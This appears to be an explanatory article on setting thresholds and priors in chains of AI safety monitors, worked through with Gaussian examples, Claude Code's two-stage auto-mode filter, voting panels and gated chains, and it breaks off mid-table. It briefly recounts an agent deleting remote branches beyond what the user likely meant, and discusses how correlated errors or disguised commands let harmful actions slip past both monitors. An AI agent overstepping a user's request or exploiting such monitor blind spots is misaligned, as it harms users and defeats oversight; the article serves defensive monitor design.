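# Setting thresholds and priors in chains of AI monitors that see earlier verdicts

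## One monitor, one threshold, and what its verdict tells the next monitor

A chain of AI monitors is a series of classifiers, language models or people that judge the same case in turn and can take earlier verdicts into account. AI developers use these chains to catch harmful requests from users and harmful actions by AI agents, usually because careful review of every case would cost too much. Whoever builds a chain must decide how suspicious a case has to look before each monitor flags it. Statistical decision theory gives an exact answer for a monitor working alone, but the answer is harder to find for a monitor in a chain because it also affects the monitors after it.

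Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a chain of two monitors in its auto mode. The agent runs commands and changes files on its user's behalf, and some of those commands can do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In auto mode, a fast filter checks each potentially risky action before it runs and gives a single yes-or-no verdict on whether to block it, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the action, it goes ahead. If the filter does, a slower stage considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and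 Team plans since August 2026. It replaces permission prompts, 97% of which users approved, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Errors and their costs

Every case is either harmless (H = 0) or harmful (H = 1). The true probability that a case is harmless is p0, so the base rate of harm is 1 − p0. A monitor has graded evidence about the case, called its score, and reduces that score to a verdict of 1 (flag) or 0 (pass).

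The monitor errs when it flags a harmless case, with loss c10, or passes a harmful one, with loss c01. The first digit is the verdict and the second is the truth. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way. A miss may lead to a deleted branch or a leaked credential.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Hypothesis Testing*, a textbook chapter, warn that the rates for the two errors are conditional on different events. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 1% of flags are false; where harm is rare, most flags may be. Averaging the cost of errors over both kinds of case gives the Bayes risk:

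Bayes risk = c10 · p0 · (false-positive rate) + c01 · (1 − p0) · (miss rate)

This formula assigns zero cost to correct verdicts. If they have a cost in practice, c10 and c01 each stand for the cost of an error minus the cost of the correct verdict, and the threshold rule keeps the same form.

### The rule for a single monitor

Suppose the monitor has a score y in front of it. Flagging is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is c10 · P(harmless | y). Passing is a mistake only if the case is harmful, so its expected cost is c01 · P(harmful | y). Flagging is the cheaper verdict when

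c01 · P(harmful | y) > c10 · P(harmless | y)

Bayes' theorem separates each of these probabilities into a prior and the evidence. Let f(y | 1) be the probability density of the score y among harmful cases, and f(y | 0) its density among harmless ones. Then P(harmful | y) is proportional to (1 − p0) · f(y | 1), and P(harmless | y) is proportional to p0 · f(y | 0), with the same constant in both. The constant cancels, and the condition for flagging becomes

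L(y) = f(y | 1) / f(y | 0) > c10 · p0 / (c01 · (1 − p0))

L(y) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier this score is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. The right-hand side is the threshold. It doesn't depend on the particular case, so a designer can fix it in advance. MIT's course notes *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) derive the rule this way for a disease test. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak and Samimi, 2010) starts from the Bayes risk instead. It divides all possible scores into a region that leads to a flag and a region that leads to a pass, and puts each score in whichever region adds less to the risk. No other way of turning scores into verdicts can therefore have a lower Bayes risk.

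When a monitor outputs a trustworthy probability, the same rule is easier to use in another form: flag when P(harmful | y) is above c10 / (c10 + c01). With equal costs, this threshold is one half. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it is 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the underlying principle for machine learning in general: predict the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class.

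All of this requires a value for p0, but designers often have little basis for choosing one, as Oppenheim and Verghese point out. The usual fallback is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which caps the false-positive rate at a tolerable level and maximizes the detection rate within that cap. This approach also uses a threshold on the likelihood ratio, because no other test with the same or a lower false-positive rate detects more. A designer who does not know the base rate therefore still knows to threshold the likelihood ratio, but not where to set the threshold.

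In AI monitoring, the base rate of harm is often very low. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that over five months OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding sessions, many of them triggered by staff deliberately testing it. Alerts leave out whatever the monitor missed, so they do not measure the base rate, but they suggest that serious cases are on the order of one in ten thousand sessions or fewer. At one in ten thousand, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a monitor should flag a session only on evidence at least 9,999 times more likely if the session is harmful than if it is harmless. Few monitors ever produce such strong evidence. Weighting the two errors equally here therefore amounts to switching the monitor off, and a designer who wants it to flag anything has to treat a miss as much worse than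 a false alarm.

### The Gaussian example

Much of the theory of chains models the score as H plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Scores for harmless cases are therefore centred on 0 and those for harmful cases on 1, and the two groups overlap more as σ increases. *Social Teaching* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) used this model with σ = 1 in the first study of the question at issue here, and *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) extended it to monitors with different amounts of noise.

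The logarithm of the likelihood ratio in this model is (y − 1/2) / σ². A score of 1/2 is halfway between the two centres and favours neither, and every step away from it shifts the evidence by the same factor. Putting this into the rule turns the threshold on the likelihood ratio into a threshold on the score itself:

threshold = 1/2 + σ² · ln( c10 · q / (c01 · (1 − q)) )

This formula replaces the p0 in the earlier rule with q, the working prior, which is the probability of "harmless" that the monitor acts on. If the monitor uses the true base rate, then q = p0, but the two can differ.

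With p0 = 0.3, σ = 1, equal costs of 1 and a monitor that uses the true prior, the threshold is 1/2 + ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.35. The monitor flags 63.6% of harmless cases and misses 8.9% of harmful ones, so its Bayes risk is 0.3 × 0.636 + 0.7 × 0.089, or about 0.253. In 1,000 cases that makes roughly 191 false alarms and 62 misses. Without any evidence, the best policy is to flag everything, which has a risk of 0.300. A monitor this weak that ignores the base rate and puts its threshold at the neutral score of 1/2 has a risk of 0.309, so it does worse here than flagging everything. The prior matters less when the evidence is better. With σ² = 0.25, it shifts the threshold only from 1/2 to 0.29, and the risk falls to about 0.139.

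The example's 70% base rate of harm is far above the figures from OpenAI, but the example also applies to monitors that rarely see harm, because the rule depends on p0 and the costs only through the combination c10 · p0 / (c01 · (1 − p0)). A monitor that faces one harmful case in ten thousand, and for which a miss costs about 23,000 times as much as a false alarm, has the same threshold and error rates, and only the scale of its Bayes risk differs.

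### What a verdict tells the next monitor

Now let a second monitor judge the same case. It has its own score and also sees the first monitor's verdict, though not the first monitor's score. The verdict is evidence like any other, and the second monitor can treat it accordingly. In terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm), the update is a single multiplication:

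new odds of harm = old odds of harm × P(verdict | harmful) / P(verdict | harmless)

If the verdict was a flag, the multiplier is the first monitor's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. After a pass it is the miss rate divided by the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. In the Gaussian example the odds of harm start at 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A flag multiplies them by 0.911/0.636, only 1.43, since this monitor flags most harmless cases too. A pass multiplies them by 0.089/0.364, or 0.24. The second monitor then applies the ordinary single-monitor rule to its own score, with the updated probability in place of the original prior. If it has the same noise as the first monitor, the results are these:

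| What the monitor has seen before its own score | Probability of harm | Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.700 | −0.35 | 0.636 | 0.089 |
| A flag from stage 1 | 0.770 | −0.71 | 0.760 | 0.044 |
| A pass from stage 1 | 0.363 | 1.06 | 0.144 | 0.525 |

The second monitor needs less evidence of its own to flag if the first monitor flagged, and much more if the first monitor passed the case. When both monitors use the true prior, the Bayes risk of the final verdict is 0.221, compared with 0.253 for one monitor alone.

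The second monitor or its designer needs the first monitor's error rates to do this multiplication, because a flag carries less weight when the monitor flags actions freely. Claude Code's fast filter flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of 52 actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. A flag from it therefore multiplies the odds of harm by about 11, and a pass divides them by about 14. If one action in ten thousand were harmful, a flag would raise the probability of harm to about one in 900, so nearly all flags would still be false. The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. This uncertainty hardly affects the weight of a flag, but the odds of harm after a pass are proportional to the miss rate and could easily be half or twice as large.

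The update also assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent once the truth about the case is fixed. Their scores will still agree more often than chance, because both respond to whether the case is harmful. Conditional independence means that this is the only reason for the extra agreement. The assumption fails if, for example, a disguised command fools both monitors for the same reason. If the second monitor duplicates the first, it adds no information, but the multiplication counts the same evidence twice. The assumption is doubtful for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten model judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a figure of 2.2 for a panel of nine.

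Even where the scores are independent in this sense, a third monitor cannot simply multiply the odds of harm by two separate ratios. The second verdict already depends on the first, as Rhim and Goyal stress, so the third monitor has to use the second monitor's error rates given the first one's verdict, which are in the last two rows of the table. A flag that follows a flag multiplies the odds of harm by only 0.956/0.760, or 1.26. A flag that follows a pass multiplies them by 0.475/0.144, or 3.3, because the second monitor flags what the first passed only when its own score is high.

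### Open and gated chains

The calculation so far is for an open chain, in which the second monitor judges every case and may overturn the first in either direction. Claude Code has a gated chain, in which the second stage sees only the cases the first has flagged.

```
Open chain:   case → stage 1 → flag or pass → stage 2 → final verdict

Gated chain:  case → stage 1 → pass → allowed for good
                             → flag → stage 2 → final verdict
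```

Gating saves money when most cases are harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection in images, where a first layer that needed little computation rejected the great majority of negatives and left the heavier computation for the rest. In Claude Code, the fast filter clears over 90% of the ordinary actions that reach it.

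A gated chain cannot catch a harmful case that stage 1 has passed, because it flags a case only if both stages do. If the stages' errors are independent given the truth, the chain's detection rate is the product of the two detection rates, and its false-positive rate is the product of the two false-positive rates, as *Agentic Security* (2026) sets out in an analysis of automated security testing. The second stage's rates are those at the threshold it uses after a flag. Each product is smaller than the first stage's corresponding rate, so a second stage can remove false alarms but cannot raise detection above the first stage's level. In the Gaussian example, gating the chain without changing any threshold raises the miss rate from 0.087 to 0.129, lowers the false-positive rate from 0.536 to 0.483, and raises the Bayes risk from 0.221 to 0.235.

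The second stage in a gated chain judges only cases that the first stage flagged, even if its prompt doesn't mention the flag. Its prior should therefore be the share of harmless cases among those flagged, which can be far from the share among all cases. *Agentic Security* adds that the simple products stop holding when both stages use the same model family with different prompts, because they then tend to fail on the same inputs. Claude Code's two stages use the same prompt apart from the final instruction, so the products may not describe them well.

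### Should every stage use the true base rate?

A monitor working alone can't lower its Bayes risk by acting on a prior other than p0, the true base rate. A chain of monitors sometimes can, because only the last verdict takes effect. The first monitor's errors matter only through their effect on the second monitor's decision, and Rhim and Goyal proved that the threshold that makes the first verdict right most often is generally not the one that makes it most useful to the next stage. The 0.221 for the open chain is the risk when every stage uses the true base rate, updates on the verdicts before it, and minimises its own expected cost. With p0 = 0.3, Seo and colleagues calculated a risk of 0.2214 when both monitors use the true prior and 0.2186 when each uses a suitably chosen wrong one, a reduction of little more than 1%.

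## Deciding what the next monitor sees: nothing, a verdict or a score

Before setting any threshold, the designer of a chain has to choose whether each monitor passes on nothing, its verdict, or the score behind the verdict. The table compares these options in the Gaussian example (p0 = 0.3, σ = 1, equal costs) for two equally good monitors. The second monitor makes the final decision, and both use the true base rate.

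| What the second monitor has besides its own score | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.636 | 0.089 | 0.253 |
| The first monitor's verdict | 0.536 | 0.087 | 0.221 |
| The first monitor's score | 0.457 | 0.096 | 0.204 |

In the last row, the monitor has both scores and can average them. The average behaves like one score with half the noise variance, so putting σ² = 1/2 into the threshold formula gives its threshold, 0.076. Passing the score instead of the verdict leads to about 24 fewer false alarms and about 6 more misses per 1,000 cases.

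### What a score loses when it becomes a verdict

Suppose the first monitor gives one case a score of −0.3 and another a score of 2. Both scores are above its threshold of −0.35, so it flags both cases. A score of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one. A score of −0.3 is less than half as likely in a harmful case, so it is evidence of harmlessness, and the monitor flags that case only because 70% of all cases are harmful. The second monitor sees only the flag, so its threshold is −0.71 for both cases. If it saw the first monitor's score, its threshold would be 0.45 after a score of −0.3 and −1.85 after a score of 2.

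Rhim and Goyal describe a verdict as a coarse version of the score that also reflects the monitor's prior. The closer that prior is to 0 or 1, the more the verdict reflects it rather than the score. So when harm is rare and the first monitor passes nearly everything, a pass gives the next monitor very little information.

Better thresholds recover only a small part of the loss. The best wrong priors that Seo and colleagues found lower the risk to 0.2186. If the second monitor also knows the first one's real error rates, and the designer optimises all the thresholds together, the risk falls to about 0.217, the lowest possible when the first monitor passes on only a yes or no. Passing the score instead lowers the risk by 0.017, about four times as much as the best choice of thresholds.

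The first monitor can also report one of three grades, which is a useful compromise between a verdict and a score. It grades scores below −0.4 as low, scores above 0.8 as high, and the rest as medium. This reduces the risk to about 0.210, nearly two thirds of the way from the risk with a verdict to the risk with a score. Four grades, with cuts at −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2, reduce it to 0.208. A language model that can't produce a trustworthy probability may still be able to grade cases this way, but the designer has to measure how often each grade occurs among harmful and among harmless cases.

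The loss persists in larger groups. *Keep Ballots Secret* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) compares two ways of combining N equally good monitors with Gaussian noise. Pooling their scores multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by N, while a majority vote on their verdicts multiplies it by about 2N/π, or 0.64N, when N is large. A large voting panel therefore needs about 57% more monitors to match the pooled scores.

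A monitor can pass on a probability of harm without passing on the raw evidence, such as a user's private files. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) discusses networks whose members share only their beliefs, meaning the probability each assigns to every hypothesis. If the observations are independent over time and across members, the error probability can shrink as fast in the long run as it would for a central decision-maker with all the data.

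### When the final decision is a vote

An earlier verdict is useful evidence in a chain where the last verdict decides, but it may not help a panel whose votes count equally. *Keep Ballots Secret* covers panels that flag a case when at least L of N monitors vote to flag it. The monitors vote in turn, agree on how bad each type of error is, and choose their thresholds to minimise the panel's Bayes risk rather than their own. If their scores are equally good and independent given the truth, the best thresholds are the same whether or not they see the earlier votes.

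This happens because an earlier vote carries information about the case but also changes the effect the next vote can have. With three monitors from the Gaussian example and a majority rule, two votes are enough to flag a case. The best common threshold is about 0.125, at which each monitor flags 45.0% of harmless cases and 80.9% of harmful ones. Suppose the first monitor votes to flag and the second can see that vote.

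1. The second monitor treats the flag as evidence. The odds of harm rise by a factor of 0.809/0.450, or 1.80, which would lower its threshold from the single-monitor value of −0.35 to −0.93.
2. One more flag will now settle the matter. The second monitor's vote makes a difference only if the third monitor votes to pass, so it should choose its threshold as if that were going to happen.
3. A pass from the third monitor would multiply the odds of harm by 0.191/0.550, or 0.35. This raises the threshold by 1.06, back to 0.125.

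If the first monitor votes to pass, each of the two steps moves the threshold the other way. The pass raises it to 0.71. An overall flag now requires both remaining monitors to flag, so the second monitor's vote matters only if the third flags. Assuming that flag lowers the threshold by 0.59, to 0.125 again. A monitor that sees no votes should use the same threshold, because its vote matters only if the other two split. In every case, the monitor should act as if one of the others had flagged and the other had passed. If the monitors are equally good, it doesn't matter which one flagged.

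Rhim and Goyal proved the result for two monitors and extended it to larger panels by induction. After the first vote, the remaining monitors face the same problem as a smaller panel with a new prior and voting rule. The proof assumes that the first monitor keeps the same threshold when others can see its vote. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (Rhim and Goyal, 2014) reports numerical checks that support this assumption for up to nine monitors. The later paper also shows that seeing only some of the earlier votes does not change the best result.

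In *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, the economists Dekel and Piccione (2000) reached a similar conclusion about voters who act strategically. Suppose all voters use the same strategy in a simultaneous vote, the strategy responds to their private information, and no voter gains by abandoning it. Then no voter gains by abandoning it in a sequential vote either. Sequential voting can also have other equilibria. It can do better than simultaneous voting in some cases, but only if some voters become less likely to support an option when their own evidence favours it.

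The cancellation depends on setting thresholds that suit the panel as a whole. With the threshold of 0.125, the three-monitor panel has a Bayes risk of 0.194. If each monitor votes blind and uses the threshold that would be best for it alone, −0.35, the panel flags 70% of harmless cases and its risk rises to 0.225. Letting these monitors see the earlier votes, with each threshold still set to be best for that monitor alone, lowers the risk to 0.211. Hiding votes can therefore increase the risk of a badly tuned panel, although it does not increase the risk of a well-tuned one.

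### Panels of unequal quality

When some monitors are more accurate than others, counting their votes equally ignores that difference. A later monitor that sees how each earlier one voted can partly compensate, for example by requiring stronger evidence before it contradicts an accurate monitor. Rhim and Goyal calculated the effect for three monitors with noise variances of 0.25, 1 and 2.25 under majority rule. Open voting, where later monitors see earlier votes, performed better than secret voting in every order, and the best order had the monitor with variance 1 vote first. With four monitors and two flags required, the second-best monitor should vote first. These results are numerical, and Rhim and Goyal could not say whether the patterns hold for other kinds of noise or for larger panels. They also left open how much open voting would help if the panel weighted each vote by the monitor's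 quality.

Unanimity rules are an exception. If all monitors must flag before the panel does, a monitor's vote matters only when all the others flag. A designer can therefore set its threshold on that assumption without showing it any votes, whatever the quality of the other monitors. The same holds if a single flag is enough, because a vote then matters only when all the others pass the case. Under both rules, the order in which the monitors vote doesn't affect the best thresholds or the risk. Dekel and Piccione's result for unanimous votes therefore also holds for voters of unequal quality.

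A gated chain follows the first of these rules, so the designer doesn't need to pass the flag to the second stage. If the scores are independent, swapping the stages changes the chain's running cost but not its lowest achievable Bayes risk.

### Several advisers and one final judge

*Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs* (Seo, Raman and Varshney, 2019) analyses a third arrangement, between the chain and the panel. Several advisers judge a case without seeing one another's verdicts, then send their verdicts to a final judge, which also has its own score. If the advisers' scores are independent given the truth, their verdicts are too, so the judge, unlike the last monitor in a chain, can multiply the odds of harm by a separate ratio for each adviser.

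With two advisers, one judge and p0 = 0.3, the risk is 0.1976 if all three use the true base rate. It rises to about 0.1984 in an open chain of three, where the second monitor also sees the first one's verdict. The difference is negligible, but hiding the first verdict also lets the first two monitors run at the same time.

| Three equally good monitors | Bayes risk |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, votes hidden, each uses its single-monitor threshold | 0.225 |
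| Majority vote, votes visible, each tries to be right itself | 0.211 |
| Open chain, true base rate | 0.198 |
| Two advisers and a judge, true base rate | 0.198 |
| Majority vote, thresholds set for the panel | 0.194 |
| Two advisers and a judge, best priors | 0.192 |
| All three scores pooled | 0.167 |

Pooling the scores beats every arrangement of verdicts by a wide margin. The best priors in the table are 0.396 for the advisers and 0.737 for the judge, but they help only when used together. If the judge uses 0.737 while the advisers keep the true value of 0.3, the risk is 0.2039, which is higher than if all three used 0.3.

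With very many advisers, monitors no longer need to be tuned to the base rate. *Social Learning with Beliefs in a Parallel Network*, by Seo, Raman and Varshney, shows that giving every monitor the neutral threshold of 1/2 then makes the risk fall as fast as any rule can, whatever the base rate. In the long run, each further adviser cuts the risk by about 7.6%, compared with 11.8% if the judge received scores instead of verdicts. Few real systems have enough advisers to rely on this, especially where harm is rare and the prior is therefore strong.

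These comparisons assume that each monitor judges once, on the evidence it already has. Some AI monitors can instead read more files or reason for longer before giving a verdict. *Decentralized Detection with Signaling* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2010) studies two observers that can each keep measuring, with a penalty for each measurement, or stop and send a verdict to the other. For a lone observer, the best rule is to stop once the probability it assigns to harm is high enough or low enough. With two observers, this rule may not be the best, because each can also learn from the other's silence.

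### When to withhold a verdict or a score

A designer might withhold a score because the next monitor may misread its scale. A classifier's 0.8 and a language model's 0.8 can stand for very different odds of harm. Some error is tolerable. In the two-monitor example, if the second monitor overstates the first one's log likelihood ratio by a factor of two, the risk is 0.218, still slightly below the 0.221 for a correctly weighed verdict. With a factor of three, the risk is 0.236, and the verdict would have been better. A designer with labelled cases can avoid the problem by converting each monitor's scores into measured likelihood ratios. Without such cases, passing on the score is risky, but the designer would also have to guess how much weight to give a verdict.

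A verdict can also do harm if the next monitor gives it too much weight. In the extreme case, the second monitor copies the first. If the two are equally accurate, copying only wastes the second monitor, and the risk returns to 0.253. The harm is greater when a monitor follows a less accurate filter. A monitor with σ² = 0.25 has a risk of 0.139 alone, and copying a filter with σ² = 1 would raise it to 0.253. This could happen in practice, since language models are known to conform to earlier verdicts. A monitor also can't work out the right weight for itself, because a single yes or no reveals very little about another monitor's threshold, as Seo and colleagues point out.

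The designer may also want the monitors' errors to stay independent. If the second monitor judges without seeing the first verdict, its disagreements help show where the first goes wrong. If it has seen that verdict, its agreement may only be deference. Hiding the verdict doesn't remove errors that share a cause, but it keeps the second monitor from copying the first one's mistakes.

A verdict hidden from the next monitor can still count in the final decision. Both monitors can score the case without seeing each other's output, and a short program can then add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and compare the sum with ln(c10 · p0 / (c01 · (1 − p0))). In the Gaussian example this gives a risk of 0.204, the same as sharing scores. If the scores are not independent given the truth, the designer can fit a correction on labelled cases that both monitors have scored.

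### A procedure for choosing

1. If the scores are on a known scale, combine them in a program and let the monitors judge blind. Show a score to the next monitor only if it needs the score to direct its own investigation.
2. If reliable scores are not available, ask for three or four grades and measure how often each occurs among harmful and harmless cases.
3. If only verdicts are available and the last monitor decides, pass them on with their measured error rates. First test whether the last monitor does better with them than without. If it doesn't, combine its blind verdict with the earlier ones in a program.
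4. If votes decide and the monitors are about equally good, hide the votes and set the thresholds for the voting rule. Do the same under a unanimity rule, whatever the monitors' quality.
5. If votes decide and quality differs, weight the votes by measured accuracy. Where the rule requires equal votes, let later monitors see the earlier ones and test several orders.

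## Setting the thresholds when each monitor's error rates are known

Suppose a designer knows the false-positive rate and miss rate of every monitor in a chain at each possible threshold, and wants the thresholds that minimize the Bayes risk of the last verdict. The last monitor's threshold is easy to set because that monitor should use the true base rate. The first monitor should usually use a different rate, and in a gated chain the difference can be large.

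### The last monitor

The last monitor's verdict takes effect directly, so it can follow the single-monitor rule after updating on the first monitor's verdict, v. Its threshold on its own likelihood ratio is

[c10 · p0 / (c01 · (1 − p0))] × [P(v | harmless) / P(v | harmful)]

The first bracket is the usual threshold for a single monitor, which includes the true base rate. The second is the update on the earlier verdict. *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis's review of systems in which several sensors report to one decision-maker, derives the same form for any number of independent messages. That form multiplies the true prior by the probability of each message under each hypothesis.

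The last monitor should start from p0 even if the first monitor's threshold is so poor that it flags almost everything or almost nothing, provided the last monitor uses the first monitor's real error rates. A distorted prior can help only when the last monitor has those rates wrong.

### The first monitor

Let F1 and M1 be the first monitor's false-positive rate and miss rate. The second monitor has two thresholds, one for use after a flag and one after a pass, so it has two pairs of error rates: F2(flag) and M2(flag), and F2(pass) and M2(pass). The Bayes risk of the final verdict is

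R = c10 · p0 · [F1 · F2(flag) + (1 − F1) · F2(pass)] + c01 · (1 − p0) · [(1 − M1) · M2(flag) + M1 · M2(pass)]

Now raise the first monitor's threshold t slightly. F1 falls at the rate f1(t | 0), the density of harmless scores at the threshold, and M1 rises at the rate f1(t | 1). The risk therefore changes at the rate

dR/dt = −c10 · p0 · [F2(flag) − F2(pass)] · f1(t | 0) + c01 · (1 − p0) · [M2(pass) − M2(flag)] · f1(t | 1)

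At the best threshold this is zero, which means that

f1(t | 1) / f1(t | 0) = c10 · p0 · [F2(flag) − F2(pass)] / (c01 · (1 − p0) · [M2(pass) − M2(flag)])

A monitor that acts on a working prior q1 flags when its likelihood ratio exceeds c10 · q1 / (c01 · (1 − q1)). Setting the two expressions equal cancels the costs and leaves

q1 / (1 − q1) = [p0 / (1 − p0)] × [F2(flag) − F2(pass)] / [M2(pass) − M2(flag)]

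Rhim and Goyal derived this condition for two equally good monitors, and Seo and colleagues proved it for monitors whose evidence differs in quality. When the first monitor flags, the second monitor's false-positive rate rises and its miss rate falls. The numerator on the right is the size of that rise, and the denominator is the size of that fall.

A wrong flag from the first monitor matters only if it turns a final pass into a false alarm, which happens in a harmless case with probability F2(flag) − F2(pass). A wrong pass matters only if it turns a final flag into a miss, which happens in a harmful case with probability M2(pass) − M2(flag). The first monitor should therefore weigh its two errors by how much each one changes the second monitor's probability of flagging. Whether its own verdict is right doesn't enter the formula. If both errors change that probability equally, the ratio is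 1 and the true base rate is the right prior for the first monitor too. With Gaussian noise this happens only when p0 = c01 / (c10 + c01), where base rate and costs balance and the single-monitor threshold is the neutral score of 1/2.

The derivative holds the second monitor's thresholds fixed, although in practice they would change with the first monitor's threshold. This is harmless at the optimum because the second monitor's thresholds already minimize the risk there, and a small shift in them has a negligible effect on it.

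### The open chain, worked through

In the running example (p0 = 0.3, σ = 1, equal costs), the first monitor starts with the true prior. A flag then raises the second monitor's false-positive rate by 0.616, from 0.144 to 0.760, and lowers its miss rate by 0.481, from 0.525 to 0.044. The ratio of the rise to the fall is 1.28, so the first monitor's odds of "harmless" should be 0.429 × 1.28 = 0.549, which is a working prior of 0.354 instead of 0.3. The first monitor should flag a little less often because its wrong flags influence the second monitor more than its wrong passes do.

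The second monitor then has to adjust to the new error rates, and the ratio changes again. A few rounds settle the matter:

| Round | First monitor's working prior q1 | First monitor's threshold | Bayes risk after the second monitor adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | −0.35 | 0.2214 |
| 1 | 0.354 | −0.10 | 0.2185 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.02 | 0.2177 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.09 | 0.2175 |
| Limit | 0.415 | 0.16 | 0.2174 |

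At the limit, the second monitor still uses p0 = 0.3, and its threshold is −0.95 after a flag and 0.69 after a pass. The chain now makes about 150 false alarms and 67 misses in 1,000 cases, compared with 161 and 61 at the start, a net reduction of about four errors.

At the new threshold, the first monitor's verdicts taken alone have a higher risk, 0.271 instead of 0.253. But they are more useful to the second monitor because they are less predictable. A flag now multiplies the odds of harm by 1.83 instead of 1.43. Tsitsiklis warns against reading such messages as tentative decisions, because the best messages may be very poor decisions when judged on their own.

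The designer has to adjust both monitors' thresholds together. If the designer raises the first monitor's threshold to 0.16 but leaves the second monitor's thresholds as they were, the risk is 0.2221, slightly higher than if no thresholds had changed. A team can easily make this mistake by retuning a filter without telling the people who run the next stage.

The exact value of q1 matters much less. Any q1 between about 0.38 and 0.45 keeps the risk within 0.0003 of the minimum, as long as the second monitor knows the resulting error rates. Even the neutral threshold of 1/2, which ignores the base rate, gives a risk of 0.2192, lower than the true prior does. Tsitsiklis similarly reports that, in numerical experiments by others, moderate changes in the thresholds of the monitors that report to the final one hardly affect the risk.

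### Coupled thresholds

The idea that each monitor's threshold depends on the others' error rates is much older than AI monitoring. In *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, Tenney and Sandell (1981) extended classical detection theory from one sensor to a team of two detectors, which have their own evidence and share a loss function but cannot communicate. Sandell (1984), in a report for the US Air Force called *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory*, summarises the result: each detector should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold, and the two thresholds solve a pair of coupled nonlinear equations. In a 1983 MIT thesis, Ekchian added a one-way link between the detectors, which gives the open chain of two monitors. The receiving detector then needs two thresholds, one for each message it might get.

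Contrary to intuition, equally good monitors can need different thresholds, as one of Tenney and Sandell's examples, retold by Tsitsiklis, shows. Suppose both verdicts take effect, and the penalty is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and very large if both are wrong. The two monitors should then use clearly different thresholds, one lenient and one strict, so that they rarely agree and are therefore rarely both wrong. Tsitsiklis also cites a counterexample in which only the final error matters, but adds that in numerical trials, equal thresholds for sensors that report to a common judge often worsen performance little or not at all.

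The equations become harder when monitors can choose how much evidence to gather. Each monitor then has two thresholds. It passes the case if its evidence falls below the lower one, flags the case if its evidence rises above the upper one, and otherwise keeps gathering evidence. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) proves that, for two monitors with independent observations, both of the second monitor's thresholds should depend on the message it has received from the first. Even without communication, according to Sandell, setting the thresholds for two detectors that may each take up to N measurements means solving 4N − 2 equations in as many unknowns, or 38 equations when N is 10.

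All of this assumes that the monitors share a goal. In *Sequential Binary Hypothesis Testing with Competing Agents under Information Asymmetry*, Raghavan, Niazi and Johansson credit Tenney and Sandell with the cooperative theory, then study two agents that compete to reach a confident answer first. Each agent's best policy is to report its true belief or the opposite with equal probability, and the other's best response is to ignore those reports when forming its own belief. The formula for q1 would therefore be useless if the first monitor were uncooperative.

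For a designer, the practical attraction of the coupled equations is how little they require. The dissertation *Performance and fault tolerance of distributed detection networks* shows that each local threshold depends on the other detectors only through their false-alarm and detection rates, and that these rates are also enough to calculate the performance of the whole network. Nobody has to know the shape of the noise. With the second monitor held fixed, the part of the risk that the first monitor controls is

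A · F1 + B · M1, where A = c10 · p0 · [F2(flag) − F2(pass)] and B = c01 · (1 − p0) · [M2(pass) − M2(flag)]

The designer can run the first monitor on labelled cases, tabulate F1 and M1 at each candidate threshold, and pick the one with the smallest sum. In the first round of the example, A is 0.185 and B is 0.337.

### Gated chains

In a gated chain, the second monitor never flags a case that the first has passed, so F2(pass) is 0 and M2(pass) is 1. With F2 and D2 for the second monitor's false-positive and detection rates on the cases it does see, the condition becomes

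q1 / (1 − q1) = [p0 / (1 − p0)] × F2 / D2

Any useful monitor flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones, so F2 / D2 is below 1. The first monitor should therefore always act as if harm were more common than it is, which means flagging more readily than it would alone. In an open chain, the adjustment can go in either direction.

As under any unanimity rule, the first monitor decides as though the second had already flagged, and F2 / D2 is the update on that flag. The second monitor updates on the first one's flag in the same way, using F1 / D1.

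In a more realistic example, harm occurs in 1% of cases, a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and both monitors have noise of σ = 0.5. Flagging nothing gives an average loss of 0.200 per case, where one false alarm is a loss of 1. The single-monitor threshold is 1/2 + 0.25 · ln(0.99 / 0.20), or 0.90. The table compares ways of using two such monitors. It leaves out the cost of running the second monitor, which can change the best thresholds.

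| Arrangement | Stage 1 threshold | Stage 2 threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 0.90 | none | 3.6% | 42.1% | 0.120 |
| Gated, both at the single-monitor threshold | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.1% | 66.4% | 0.134 |
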